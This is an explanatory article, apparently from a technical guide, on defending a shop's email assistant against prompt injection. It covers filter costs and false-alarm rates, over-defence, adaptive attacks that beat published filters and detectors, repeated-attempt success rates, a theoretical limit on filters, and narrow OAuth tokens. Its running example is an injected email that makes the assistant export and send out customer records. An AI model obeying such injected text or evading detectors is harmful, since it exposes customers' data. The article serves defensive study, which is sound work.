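If an average email has 500 tokens, the shop's filter has to process 5 million tokens for every 10,000 emails. Gao, Cumming and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware LLM Agents for Geospatial Data Retrieval*, list prices from March 2026 for several models that could serve as judges, and modelcompare.dev's *Prompt Guard 2 86M* page gives a price for the hosted classifier. For input alone, the bill would be:

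| Model | Price per million input tokens | Cost of 10,000 emails |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | $0.04 | $0.20 |
| GPT-5 Nano | $0.05 | $0.25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | $0.25 | $1.25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $2.00 | $10.00 |
| GPT-5 Pro | $21.00 | $105.00 |

The judge's instructions and output add to these figures, but screening emails once still costs little with most models. Delay can matter more. In the eBay test, Prompt Guard 2 took 44 milliseconds per text on local hardware, and the GPT-5.5 judge took 3.9 seconds over a network. A customer waiting for an email won't notice four seconds, but an agent that makes ten tool calls takes 39 seconds longer if the judge checks each response.

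Each action check processes more tokens than the last, because the checker receives the history again at every step. If every step adds 1,000 tokens, checking ten steps means processing 1,000 + 2,000 + … + 10,000 = 55,000 tokens. Wang and colleagues found that running an agent with defences that act during execution cost up to three times as much as running it undefended.

According to Red Hat, a filter fast enough to screen every prompt is usually a weaker model than the one it protects, so it may miss an injection that the main model can interpret. An equally capable filter makes every prompt slower and more expensive to process.

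### When almost every email is harmless

Take the shop's 10,000 emails again, now as one day's post with ten injections among them. A filter that catches 95% of the injections and wrongly flags 1% of the other emails gives 9.5 true alarms and 99.9 false ones on an average day. The share of alarms that are real, called precision, is

9.5 / (9.5 + 99.9) ≈ 9%

A better catch rate hardly changes this. Even if the filter caught all ten injections, precision would still be about 9%. The false positive rate matters far more:

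| False positive rate | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.5 | 99.9 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 9.5 | 10.0 | 49% |
| 0.01% | 9.5 | 1.0 | 90% |

If each alarm takes staff two minutes to review, the 1% filter creates more than three and a half hours of work a day, nearly all of it on harmless emails.

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, hides this problem. A filter that never flags anything would be 99.9% accurate at the shop. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) gives a similar example from LLMail-Inject, a public challenge in which contestants attacked an email assistant. Fewer than 1% of submissions succeeded completely, so a detector of complete successes that flagged nothing would be over 99% accurate.

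Test sets with many attacks are also a poor guide to the workload. The eBay mixture was 88% attacks, and Lan and colleagues warn that its pooled results do not carry over to ordinary traffic. The shop would need to test its filter on tens of thousands of its own harmless emails to find out whether the filter meets a target of 0.01%.

### Harmless text with suspicious words

Some harmless texts are more likely than others to trigger false alarms, because classifiers learn which words are common in attacks and may flag them wherever they occur. Researchers call this over-defence. NotInject, a test set created by the team behind the detector InjecGuard (since renamed PIGuard), measures it using harmless prompts that each contain one, two or three words typical of injections.

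*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) ran several current guard models on NotInject. Granite wrongly flagged 1.8% of prompts with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three. Qwen3Guard's rate rose from 0% to 3.5%, and Llama Guard 4's from 0% to 2.7%. LLaDA-Guard and ShieldGemma flagged none. A filter that never flags anything would also get a perfect result, so these figures mean little without the share of attacks each model misses. The groups are also so small that one false alarm adds 0.88 percentage points, which is far too coarse for the rates the shop needs.

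*Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) found that inserting a single trigger word into harmless text raised refusals by 40–50%, both in prompt guards and in models trained to resist attacks. Matched neutral words did not have this effect.

A model wrote NotInject's prompts, and its creators warned that the set may underestimate the problem with realistic text. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) therefore added 872 harmless prompts from public collections, chosen for touching on subjects such as security or instructions, and 600 harmless prompts written to resemble attacks. Its best detector wrongly flagged 1.2% of ordinary harmless texts in the standard test, but 31% of the public prompts. These rates come from deliberately difficult material and do not predict how often the detector would flag the shop's mail.

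Shire and Kim tried every threshold on three detectors they had trained, but no threshold gave any detector an F1 of at least 0.95 in the standard test while wrongly flagging 10% or less of the public prompts. F1 combines precision with the share of attacks caught, and is high only if both are high. Adding harmless look-alikes to the training data nearly eliminated false alarms on the 600 prompts Shire and Kim had written, but the false-alarm rate on the public prompts stayed well above 10%.

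The off-the-shelf detectors in their test had different weaknesses. Prompt Guard 2 wrongly flagged 15% of the difficult harmless prompts but caught only 37% of injections in the standard test. DeBERTa-PI caught 94% of those injections but wrongly flagged 80% of the difficult harmless prompts. *When Benchmarks Lie* found an even wider gap between two other classifiers on its own data. ProtectAI's wrongly flagged only 4.2% of harmless texts but caught just 8% of indirect injections, while Deepset's caught 99.8% of attacks but flagged 82.4% of harmless texts.

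### The same sentence for two different agents

Even a classifier that understood every word would make some errors, because the sentence alone does not determine whether it is an injection. An agent that handles requests for personal data should follow the instruction "Send the full order history for this account to the address below" once it has confirmed the customer's identity. The same sentence in a stranger's email to the support assistant may be an attempt to steal the records. A filter that receives only the sentence must score it the same in both cases.

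One remedy is to write the agent's purpose into the filter. Gao and colleagues did this for an assistant that retrieves satellite data, writing the policies with NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's toolkit for setting rules around language models. The guardrail intercepted every attack in their preliminary tests.

Copty and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, automate this step. A language model extracts an "Intent Profile" from the organisation's policies, the description of the agent's role and the developer's configuration. If these conflict, the organisation's policies take precedence over the role, and the role over the configuration. The profile lists the agent's purpose, its permitted tasks, the tools and data it may use, and what it must refuse. A detector then receives the profile with each interaction and assigns one of four labels:

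| Label | Meaning | Example at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | Fits the agent's purpose | A customer asks about a late parcel |
| Out-of-scope | An honest request for something else | A customer asks for tax advice |
| Abusive | A deliberate attempt to repurpose the agent, without a security attack | Someone tries to use it as a free essay writer |
| Malicious | An explicit attack | An email tells it to export customer records |

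To test the detector, they built a benchmark in which ordinary code first fixed the agent, the action and the correct label, and GPT-5.4 then wrote the text. After automatic checks, 887 of 1,000 samples remained, covering 35 agents. A manual review of 100 found 98 correctly labelled. They compared three versions of a detector based on DeepSeek-V4-Pro:

| What the detector received | F1 averaged over four labels | F1, out-of-scope | F1, malicious |
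|---|---|---|---|
| The interaction only | 43% | 2% | 41% |
| The interaction and the raw policies and configuration | 45% | 8% | 50% |
| The interaction and the profile | 79% | 76% | 72% |

PIGuard, which can only separate injections from other text, scored 36.8% on the malicious class. Adding the raw policies raised the average by just two points, although the profile came from the same documents, so organising the information seems to have mattered more than supplying it. But the benchmark labels requests by whether they fit the agent's profile, which may favour a detector that uses a profile. The benchmark's policies were also short synthetic summaries, much tidier than a real company's.

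Copty and colleagues also tested the profile on more than 10,000 AgentDojo runs, where code checks whether an attack succeeded. The detector that used the profile had an AUROC of 0.949, compared with 0.909 for AlignmentCheck. At a threshold of 0.5, however, 96% of AlignmentCheck's alarms were correct, but only 76% of the profile detector's were. For the shop, that difference could outweigh the better AUROC. Only 97 of the runs contained no attack, so the test provides little evidence about false alarms during ordinary work.

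They also used the profile to rewrite or block incoming text, as DataFilter does. Averaged over the four classes, the protected agents responded correctly in 85% of cases, compared with 78% for DataFilter. The improvement came almost entirely from out-of-scope and abusive requests. Both methods scored 66% on malicious requests.

The shop would need to extract a profile only when its policies or the agent's configuration changed, but it would run the detector on every interaction. Copty and colleagues expect that a smaller, faster model could do the detection, but they have not tested this. A profile might allow the assistant to refund damaged goods and forbid it to export customer records. Such a profile would help against the poisoned email but not against the refund for the intact kettle, because the assistant is meant to refund kettles reported as broken.

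## How well do semantic filters hold when the attacker adapts?

Most published catch rates for filters, including Meta's 97.5% for Prompt Guard 2, come from fixed sets of attacks, but a real attacker can write another email if the filter blocks the first.

### What a fixed test measures

Suppose a filter catches 990 of 1,000 known injections. An attacker who picked from the list at random would get past it 1% of the time, but one who knew the filter would use one of the ten it misses or write a new one. A fixed test measures the average probability that a text on the list passes the filter and the model then carries out its instructions. An adaptive attacker's success depends on the highest such probability among all the texts they can find with the time and money they have.

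Wang and colleagues found that 14 of the 37 attack papers they had collected by October 2025 used automated optimisation to produce injections, while developers still tested defences mainly against hand-written templates. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, argue that such tests measured resistance to a known set of attacks, but that people took the results as evidence of resistance to attackers.

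A fixed test may not show whether a filter does anything. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) ran one of AgentDojo's standard attack texts against GPT-5 Mini with no defence in place, and it never succeeded. Even a poor filter added to that model would therefore show a 0% attack success rate on this test. A program that could revise its attacks succeeded against the same undefended model in 75% of cases.

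### Twelve defences under attack

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Four of the twelve were filters that classify text:

| Approach | Defences | Success of the adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Special prompts | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% for each |
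| Extra training of the model | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| Filters | Protect AI, Prompt Guard, PIGuard, Model Armor | 71% for PIGuard, at least 90% for the others |
| Hidden checks | DataSentinel, MELON | DataSentinel bypassed in every case; 95% for MELON |

RPO and Circuit Breakers mainly address jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden content from a model, so only ten of the defences concern prompt injection. The tests also used different tasks and models, which makes the rows hard to compare.

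Nasr and colleagues tested each defence against one or two of four kinds of attacker. The first was a program that used the model's internal calculations to choose changes to the text. The second was a language model trained with rewards for successful attacks. The third searched for better attacks by having a language model rewrite earlier attempts, with up to 800 queries per scenario. The fourth was a group of more than 500 people who competed online for $20,000 in prizes.

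For the filters and MELON, they used the search program and the human contestants. The search program produced these results on 80 AgentDojo cases, while the last column covers the whole benchmark:

| Defence | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, GPT-5 Mini | Tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
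| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| Prompt Guard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

PIGuard stopped the fixed attack every time but failed in 71% of cases once the attacker could revise the attack. It resisted better than the other filters, perhaps partly because it blocked so much that the agent completed barely half as many tasks as it did without PIGuard. Prompt Guard barely affected the agent's work but gave almost no protection. Protect AI's 81% attack success rate on GPT-5 Mini is higher than the undefended rate, but the two aren't directly comparable because Nasr and colleagues tested Protect AI on a slightly different set of cases, leaving out some attack goals.

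Many of the texts that got past the filters were not obviously harmful and did not openly conflict with the user's instructions. According to Nasr and colleagues, a filter could not flag such texts out of context without wrongly blocking many more texts. They also report that combining several filters did not stop the attacks.

The search program received the filter's verdict and confidence score after every attempt, an advantage the shop's attacker would lack. Nasr and colleagues deliberately allowed this because they wanted to know whether anyone could break each defence, not how hard it would be for an attacker with less information.

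### What the human attackers achieved

The contestants and the search program attacked the same combination of model and defence in 29 scenarios. At least one contestant succeeded in every scenario, whereas the program succeeded in 69%. Among the contestants who tried all 29, the best succeeded in 75%. Much of the group's advantage therefore came from having many people attack each target in different ways.

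Individual submissions usually failed. With GPT-5 Mini behind Prompt Guard 2, only about 1% succeeded. An operator could truthfully report this as a 99% block rate, even though attackers had beaten the defence.

The contest gives mixed evidence on whether filters made attacks harder. On Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning turned on, 0.4% of submissions succeeded with MELON, compared with 11.1% without it. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23.8% succeeded with Prompt Guard 2, compared with 9.3% without it. Neither difference is a reliable estimate of a filter's effect, because each defence was tested on only one pairing of a user's task with an attacker's goal, and contestants could put more effort into some challenges than others. Contestants could also watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, which a stranger attacking by email could not do.

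### Missed attacks behind a perfect AUROC

In *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025) tested Attention Tracker and the first version of Prompt Guard. Attention Tracker is a detector that measures whether a language model's attention has moved from the intended instruction to something in the data.

| Detector | Test set | AUROC | Harmless texts flagged | Attacks missed |
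|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard | OpenPromptInjection | 0.92 | 89% | 0% |
| Prompt Guard | MMLU-PI | 0.75 | 84% | 0% |
| Attention Tracker | OpenPromptInjection | 1.00 | 0% | 0% |
| Attention Tracker | MMLU-PI | 1.00 | 0% | 69% |

The figures in the last row can both be true because AUROC only measures whether attacks rank above harmless texts. Suppose every harmless text scores below 0.2, the attacks score between 0.3 and 0.6, and the developer has set the threshold at 0.5. The ranking is perfect, yet the detector misses every attack that scores below 0.5. A threshold of 0.25 would separate the two groups, but a developer who has only seen other data can't know that.

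All the attacks in the table followed one fixed pattern. Jia and colleagues then optimised attacks against Attention Tracker, with access to the open model it reads. The share of missed attacks rose to between 66% and 96% on OpenPromptInjection, depending on how much of the text the optimiser could change, and to 100% on MMLU-PI. Every text that escaped detection also made the model do what the attacker wanted. The exact percentages are uncertain because they used at most 50 cases from one set and 25 from the other, and a small model with 1.5 billion parameters. But the results show that a detector with no errors on a fixed test could miss most attacks from someone who had studied it.

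### What repeated attempts add

Model developers now publish how often attacks succeed when the attacker gets different numbers of attempts. *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, from The Decoder, reports that strong injections from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan succeeded against the model, which Anthropic released in November 2025, 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. Anthropic's system card, the safety report released with the model, gives much lower figures for coding agents, although Narisetty and colleagues attribute the Gray Swan figures to coding tests. In the system card, attacks on the coding agent succeeded 0.3% of the time with one attempt and 10.0% with 200 when the model reasoned at length before acting, and 0.7% and 17.5% when it did not.

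If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, an attacker would succeed 38% of the time within ten attempts and 99% within a hundred. The published figure for ten attempts is close to this, but the one for a hundred is far lower. One likely reason is that some targets are much harder than others. In an extreme case, nine targets in ten might never fall, while the tenth falls to 47% of attempts. The average would still be 4.7% per attempt, but ten attempts would break only about 10% of the targets, and further attempts would break almost no more. Attempts may also resemble one another, so a target that has survived ten will probably survive the eleventh. These explanations can't be distinguished using the published figures.

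The curve's shape also depends on where the attempts come from. Gray Swan took attacks from a public contest and selected those that worked on several models, so a hundred attempts were a hundred draws from a stock of known attacks. An attacker who learned from each failure might do better. Anthropic itself expects higher success rates from determined attackers who have time to work on a specific weakness.

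More recent models do much better on such tests. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports results on a newer Gray Swan benchmark with 28 scenarios and 1,130 selected attacks. Against Opus 5, attackers succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% with fifteen. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, they succeeded 3.1% and 20.0% of the time. At a 0.2% success rate, ten injections a day would still give the shop about seven successful attacks a year, although ordinary injections are probably weaker than those in the benchmark.

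The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on the model's browser agent in 129 scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of the situations in which people use the agent, attacks could still succeed in up to about 2.3% of situations, at 95% confidence. The article also notes that OpenAI has admitted prompt injection may never be fully solved.

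### Claude with and without an added filter

Apart from the browser result, these figures describe the resistance of a model, not the effect of a separate filter. For coding, Anthropic also tested its models with what it calls probes, which inspect the results of tool calls before the model acts on them and flag content that looks like an injected instruction. Gray Swan's attacking program made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios:

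| Model | Successful attempts, without → with probes | Scenarios broken, without → with probes |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, no extended reasoning | 17.44% → 4.11% | 38 → 26 |
| Opus 4.8, extended reasoning | 7.03% → 2.09% | 23 → 15 |
| Opus 5, no extended reasoning | 0.41% → 0.18% | 8 → 4 |
| Opus 5, extended reasoning | 0.56% → 0.18% | 13 → 4 |

The probes reduced successful attempts by between a half and three-quarters, but when the underlying model was weak, the number of scenarios the attacker could break fell by less. On Opus 4.8 without extended reasoning, successful attempts fell by about three-quarters, while the number of broken scenarios fell only from 38 to 26. Changing the model had a larger effect than adding probes, since fewer attempts succeeded against Opus 5 without probes than against Opus 4.8 with them.

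The attacking program was trained against earlier models in these same scenarios, and Anthropic then used it on the newer ones. The results therefore don't cover an attacker who has studied Opus 5 and its probes, and who could do better. But the program was trained on the exact tasks and had 200 attempts at each, advantages few real attackers would have.

Results for agents that operate a computer through its screen are less consistent. On Claude Opus 4.5 without extended reasoning, Anthropic's added safeguards halved the attack success rate at 200 attempts, from 28.6% to 14.3%. On the weaker Sonnet 4.5, the rate rose from 85.7% to 92.9%. VentureBeat reports that the rate fell from 78.6% to 57.1% on Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning. All six percentages are multiples of one-fourteenth, which suggests that the tests had only 14 scenarios. If so, the apparent rise on Sonnet 4.5 came from a single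 scenario.

### A theoretical limit on filters

Could a better filter solve the problem? Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that for some models no fast filter can. Their proof concerns harmful prompts in general and uses time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic method of sealing a message so that anyone can seal it quickly but nobody can open it without a set amount of computation. In one design, opening the puzzle requires squaring a number t times in a row and keeping only the remainder after division by N, a product of two large primes:

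x → x² → x⁴ → … → x^(2ᵗ) (mod N)

Each squaring needs the previous result, so extra processors do not help. Cryptographers believe there is no shortcut for anyone who does not know the two primes.

Ball and colleagues start with a source of varied, harmless prompts. They then construct a second source, whose prompts look the same but contain harmful instructions locked in a computational puzzle, and a model that does enough computation to solve the puzzle and follow the instructions. A filter that runs much faster than this model cannot solve the puzzle. If it could still tell the two sources apart, it could be used to break the puzzle, which the proof assumes is impossible. The filter must therefore flag harmful and harmless prompts at almost the same rate, so if it lets nearly all the harmless prompts through, it also lets through nearly all the harmful ones.

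This result holds only if time-lock puzzles exist and the filter is significantly faster than the model and has no access to its internals. Ball and colleagues also designed the model for the proof, and they accept that its behaviour may be contrived. They have not shown that Claude or GPT would follow a sealed instruction, or estimated how often a real filter fails. The theorem rules out only a fast filter that is guaranteed to work for every possible model.

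Ball and colleagues reply that cryptographers have often seen artificial-looking weaknesses become real ones. They cite the 2016 theft of more than $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum blockchain, through a flaw that had once seemed theoretical and unlikely. They also defend the assumption about speed, arguing that if a filter were as capable as the model, its developers would have to explain why they trusted the filter and not the model, and why they still needed the model.

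The experiments by Nasr and colleagues are stronger evidence about current filters than the theorem is, because the successful attacks needed no cryptography. The theorem is more relevant to what developers can hope to achieve. It supports Red Hat's objection to filters weaker than the model they protect, and it implies that more training data would not make such filters reliable in every case.

Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for filters on a model's output, even when the filter runs for longer than the model. The result applies only where harm is hard to recognise from the output, since they note that a filter is easy to build when harm is easy to recognise. For example, ordinary code can check whether the address on an outgoing email belongs to the customer who placed the order, but it may be hard to judge whether a reply contains subtly bad advice.

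### Raising the attacker's cost

These results don't rule out using a filter. Nasr and colleagues call detectors limited but useful, because they are easy to install and block some unsophisticated attacks. Most of the injections Google found on the public web were crude, so a filter might stop many of the attacks an ordinary business receives.

A filter can also force a skilled attacker to make more attempts. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search program needed a median of 13 attempts to find its first success without a defence, and between 21 and 46 with one of the four text filters. These medians exclude cases where it never succeeded, so they somewhat understate the difference. Against GPT-5 Mini, however, it needed 58 attempts with no filter and only 45 with Prompt Guard. A program can easily make thirty extra attempts, so how much the filter helps depends largely on whether anyone notices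 the failed ones.

Anthropic notes about its own tests that real attackers usually do not know exactly how their target is set up, and that repeated attempts increase the chance of detection. If the shop's filter flagged half of 46 attempts, staff would have 23 alerts about the same attacker. But a filter with a 1% false positive rate produces about a hundred false alarms a day at the shop, so staff would need some way to connect the 23 real alerts, such as their similar wording.

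Once staff have noticed an attacker, they can try to limit further attempts. On the Opus 4.5 figures, allowing ten attempts instead of a hundred would reduce the attacker's success rate from 63.0% to 33.6%. Limiting attempts works best against direct injection by a user with an account, which the shop can suspend after a few flagged messages. It is harder to limit a stranger who sends each email from a new address, because a cap on total emails would also turn away customers.

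The attacker may not need to practise on the shop. Anyone can download Prompt Guard 2 and test texts against it privately. If the shop uses a widely sold assistant, an attacker can buy a copy of that too. The shop cannot count these attempts or receive alerts about them, so a limit on attempts would apply only to the emails the attacker sends it. An attack that works on the private copy of the assistant may still fail at the shop, because the copy will lack the shop's own instructions and settings.

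### One text, many readers

Limits on attempts are weakest when an indirect injection reaches many agents. Anthropic points out that a single injection in a public web page or shared document can compromise any agent that processes it, without the attacker choosing a victim. If 100,000 agents read a page and the injection works on 0.2% of them, it compromises 200. Each agent receives only one attempt, so a rule that blocks a source after three failures never applies. An attacker can do the same by sending one email to thousands of shops that use the same assistant.

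The 200 is an average, and real outcomes could vary widely around it. A classifier with fixed settings always gives the same text the same score, so an injection that passes one copy of a filter will pass every identical copy that receives it in the same form. A filter that misses 1% of attacks may therefore let the same one text in 100 through at every shop. The main model's response to that text can still vary, because its output is partly random and each shop's instructions differ.

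This uniformity can also help the defenders. If a company runs the filter for thousands of shops, it can investigate an alert from one shop and block the same text for all the others. A shop that runs the filter itself gets no warning from attacks on other shops unless operators share their alerts. The central service still depends on someone recognising the attack. If the text passes the filter everywhere, it produces no alert, and the attack may go unnoticed until a shop discovers that its assistant has sent customer records to a stranger.

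## How do narrow access tokens limit what an agent can do?

The shop's customer database grants or refuses access based on the assistant's request and the credential sent with it, and never receives the poisoned email. If the credential covers only one customer's orders, the database refuses a request for everyone's records, regardless of what the attacker wrote or which filters the email passed.

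### The confused deputy

The term "confused deputy" is older than language models. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes an incident from the 1970s at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code, recorded usage statistics in a file in its own directory. The operators therefore let the compiler write to any file in that directory, which also held the billing records. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user gave the name of the billing file. The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records.

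Hardy argues that the code for writing the output was correct. The problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, its own permission and the user's, and could not specify which one to use. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two, but some programs needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a resource and authorise their holder to use it. The compiler would hold one for the statistics file, and the user would supply another for the debugging output. A user with no right to the billing file could not supply a capability for it.

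The shop's assistant is in the same position as the compiler, because it has the shop's authority and reads requests from strangers. Letting it switch between authorities would not help much, because it would first have to identify whose request it was carrying out, and a language model can't do that reliably. The shop's own code therefore has to choose the authority before the model runs.

### Whose authority the agent uses

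In the simplest arrangement, the assistant uses the same administrator key as the shop's other programs. The shop could instead give the assistant its own service identity. The assistant's permissions then have to cover every task it performs, so while it is answering a question about a late parcel, it can also refund any order. In the third arrangement, an employee delegates part of their authority to the assistant for a limited time.

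| Credential | What an injected instruction can reach | Who appears in the log | What stops if the shop withdraws it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared administrator key | Everything the key opens | An administrator | Every program that uses the key |
| Own service identity | Every customer, for any operation the assistant ever needs | The assistant | The assistant |
| Authority delegated by one employee | Whatever the employee may do, within the limits of the delegation | The employee and the assistant | The assistant's work for that employee |

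In impersonation, unlike delegation, the agent uses the employee's own credential, so the API cannot tell them apart. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, reports that agents often impersonate users today. If a strange refund appears in the log, an investigator cannot tell whether the employee or the agent issued it.

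Delegation alone would not protect the shop's customers. The employee who asks for answers to the morning's emails may read any customer's record, and so could an assistant with all of the employee's authority. South recommends matching an agent's permissions to those of the people who will receive its output. In support work, that is the customer who wrote the email. The assistant should therefore have only the permissions that three sets share:

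token = employee's permissions ∩ assistant's permissions ∩ permissions for this customer's case

Suppose the employee may read all orders and refund up to £500, the assistant may read all orders and refund up to £100, and the email comes from customer 20931. The intersection of these limits allows the assistant to read only that customer's orders and refund up to £100 on them. The shop has to write the rule for calculating this intersection itself, because the standards for access tokens do not include one.

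### The parts of a narrow token

OAuth is the usual framework for letting a program use a service on a person's behalf without learning their password. An authorisation server issues an access token, the client (here the assistant's software) sends it with each request, and the API checks it. Many access tokens are JSON Web Tokens, short lists of fields that the authorisation server signs. If anyone changes a field, the signature no longer matches.

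A token's scope lists the operations the token permits, such as `orders:read`, which usually covers every order. RFC 9396, an internet standard, adds a structured field where the authorisation server can specify the permitted actions and the individual record they apply to.

A token's audience is the API that should accept it. Under RFC 8707, the client names that API when it requests the token. If an attacker takes over the orders API and collects the tokens sent to it, the refunds API will reject them, provided it checks the audience. The token also expires at a set time.

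A plain access token is a bearer token, which works for anyone who has a copy. RFC 9449 describes Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), a way to bind a token to its holder. The client creates a pair of cryptographic keys, and the authorisation server puts a fingerprint of the public key in the token. With each request, the client sends a short statement of the request's method, address and time, signed with the private key. A thief who copies the token from a log cannot use it without the private key needed to sign that statement.

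The token can record who delegated authority to whom. RFC 8693 puts the employee in the `sub` field and the agent in the `act` field. If the agent passes part of the task to another agent, the `act` entries nest.

Most of these parts protect mainly against theft. In a prompt injection, however, nobody needs to steal the token, because the assistant uses its own:

| Part | Effect on a thief with a copied token | Effect on an injected assistant |
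|---|---|---|
| Scope and record | Limits the operations | Limits the operations |
| Audience | Limits the thief to one API | Little, if the assistant holds tokens for other APIs |
| Expiry | Ends the access | Little, because an attack can take seconds |
| Binding to a key | Makes the copy useless without the key | None, because the assistant's software has the key |
| Record of delegation | Helps an investigator | Helps an investigator; lets the API apply stricter rules to agents |

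A shop could therefore adopt short lifetimes and DPoP, and still let one email extract the whole database through a broad scope.

### Issue, exchange, use and revocation

The employee signs in through a browser and approves the assistant's access. The authorisation server sends back a one-time code, which the client exchanges for an access token. A method called PKCE prevents anyone else from redeeming an intercepted code. The client generates a random secret, sends only its hash with the first request, and reveals the secret when it redeems the code.

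The resulting token is still too broad for a single email, so the shop exchanges it for a narrower one under RFC 8693. When an email arrives, ordinary code identifies the customer who sent it. The code sends the authorisation server the employee's token and the assistant's own, and requests a token for that customer's orders. The server checks the request against the shop's rules and issues the new token. The model has no part in the exchange, so the injected text cannot influence which customer the token covers. However, RFC 8693 leaves the rules to the server, so a badly configured server could return a token as broad as the original.

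If the shop receives 10,000 emails a day and needs two tokens for each, the server handles 20,000 exchanges a day, or about one every four seconds. That is a light load, but each exchange adds a short delay. South describes two token formats, Macaroons and Biscuits, that let the holder add restrictions without contacting the server.

When the assistant calls the orders API, the API checks the token's signature, issuer, audience and expiry, and the DPoP statement if the token requires one. It then has to compare the request with the token's permissions. Limiting a token to customer 20931 protects other customers' orders only if the API looks up who placed the requested order.

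A revoked token may keep working until it expires if the API verifies the token's signature itself, without checking with the authorisation server that the token is still valid. This lasts at most five minutes for a token with a five-minute lifetime, but could last months for one with a one-year lifetime. The API could check with the server on every request, but this would slow each request down.

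South calls revocation largely unsolved where agents delegate to further agents, especially if the agents narrow tokens without contacting the server. The paper also suggests limiting how many times an agent may use a credential. For the shop, a use limit would protect against injection better than a short token lifetime, because an injected assistant could issue dozens of refunds in five minutes, while a single-use refund token would allow only one.

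### The assistant's token before and after

In the badly designed shop, the assistant's token might contain:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.shop.example",
  "sub": "support-assistant",
  "aud": "https://api.shop.example",
  "scope": "customers:* orders:* refunds:* mail:*",
  "iat": 1791363600,
  "exp": 1822899600
}
```

The two times are in seconds since the start of 1970 and are a year apart. The asterisks permit every operation on customers, orders, refunds and mail, and a single API accepts the token for all of them.

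Now suppose customer 20931 asks about a late parcel. After the exchange, the assistant's token for the orders API contains:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.shop.example",
  "sub": "employee-17",
  "act": {"sub": "support-assistant"},
  "aud": "https://orders.shop.example",
  "authorization_details": [{
    "type": "customer_orders",
    "actions": ["read"],
    "identifier": "customer-20931"
  }],
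  "cnf": {"jkt": "fingerprint of the assistant's public key"},
  "iat": 1791363600,
  "exp": 1791363900
}
```

For example, an agent might have a token that lasts five minutes and permits one action on one customer's orders. A second token, for the mail service, might permit one reply to the address in the customer's account.

The attacker who sends the poisoned email has no account. The shop's code finds no matching customer, so it requests no orders token, only a mail token for one reply to the sender. The attack then goes as follows:

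| Step | With the broad token | With the narrow token |
|---|---|---|
| The email enters the model's input | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| The model follows the injected instructions | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| The assistant requests all customer records | The database returns them | Fails, because the assistant has no token for customer data |
| The assistant emails the records to an outside address | The mail service sends them | Fails, because the assistant has no records and may only reply to the sender |

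Even with narrow tokens, the assistant can send the attacker anything already in the model's context. If it answers all the morning's emails in one run, the context may include other customers' orders, which it fetched earlier with valid tokens. The shop therefore has to start a new context and request new tokens for each email.

The attacker could also forge a real customer's address. The assistant would then receive a token for that customer's orders, but its reply would go to the address in the account. Neither token prevents harm from an operation that the case permits, such as a refund for the intact kettle. Preventing that requires rules on individual calls.

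Many existing services do not offer permissions this narrow. Gmail's scope for sending mail, for example, does not restrict recipients. A shop that uses Gmail would have to run its own small service that holds the broad Gmail token and accepts only narrow tokens from the assistant.

### The Salesloft Drift theft

Many companies had connected Drift, Salesloft's chat assistant for websites, to Salesforce, where they store customer records. In August 2025, attackers used stolen OAuth tokens from these connections to export data. The attackers presented the tokens to Salesforce themselves and did not need to deceive a model, so this was not a prompt injection.

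Google's threat intelligence team said the attackers exported the data between 8 and 18 August and searched it for further credentials, such as keys to cloud accounts. The team counted more than 700 potentially affected organisations. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August. Salesloft later reported that the attackers had access to its GitHub account between March and June, then took the tokens from Drift's cloud systems.

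Shorter lifetimes for access tokens might not have stopped this attack. OAuth clients often also hold long-lived refresh tokens, which they use to get new access tokens, so attackers who steal both can keep renewing their access. Binding tokens to a key would have helped only if the attackers could not also take or use the key. Narrower permissions would have reduced the loss either way. A website chat tool may need to look up and create sales contacts, but it seldom needs to export a company's entire history of support cases.

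### Authorisation in the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, is a common interface between agents and tools. A developer makes tools available through an MCP server, and the agent's software connects to it as a client. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first version did not require remote servers to authenticate anyone. The maintainers adopted OAuth in March 2025 and added audience checks that June.

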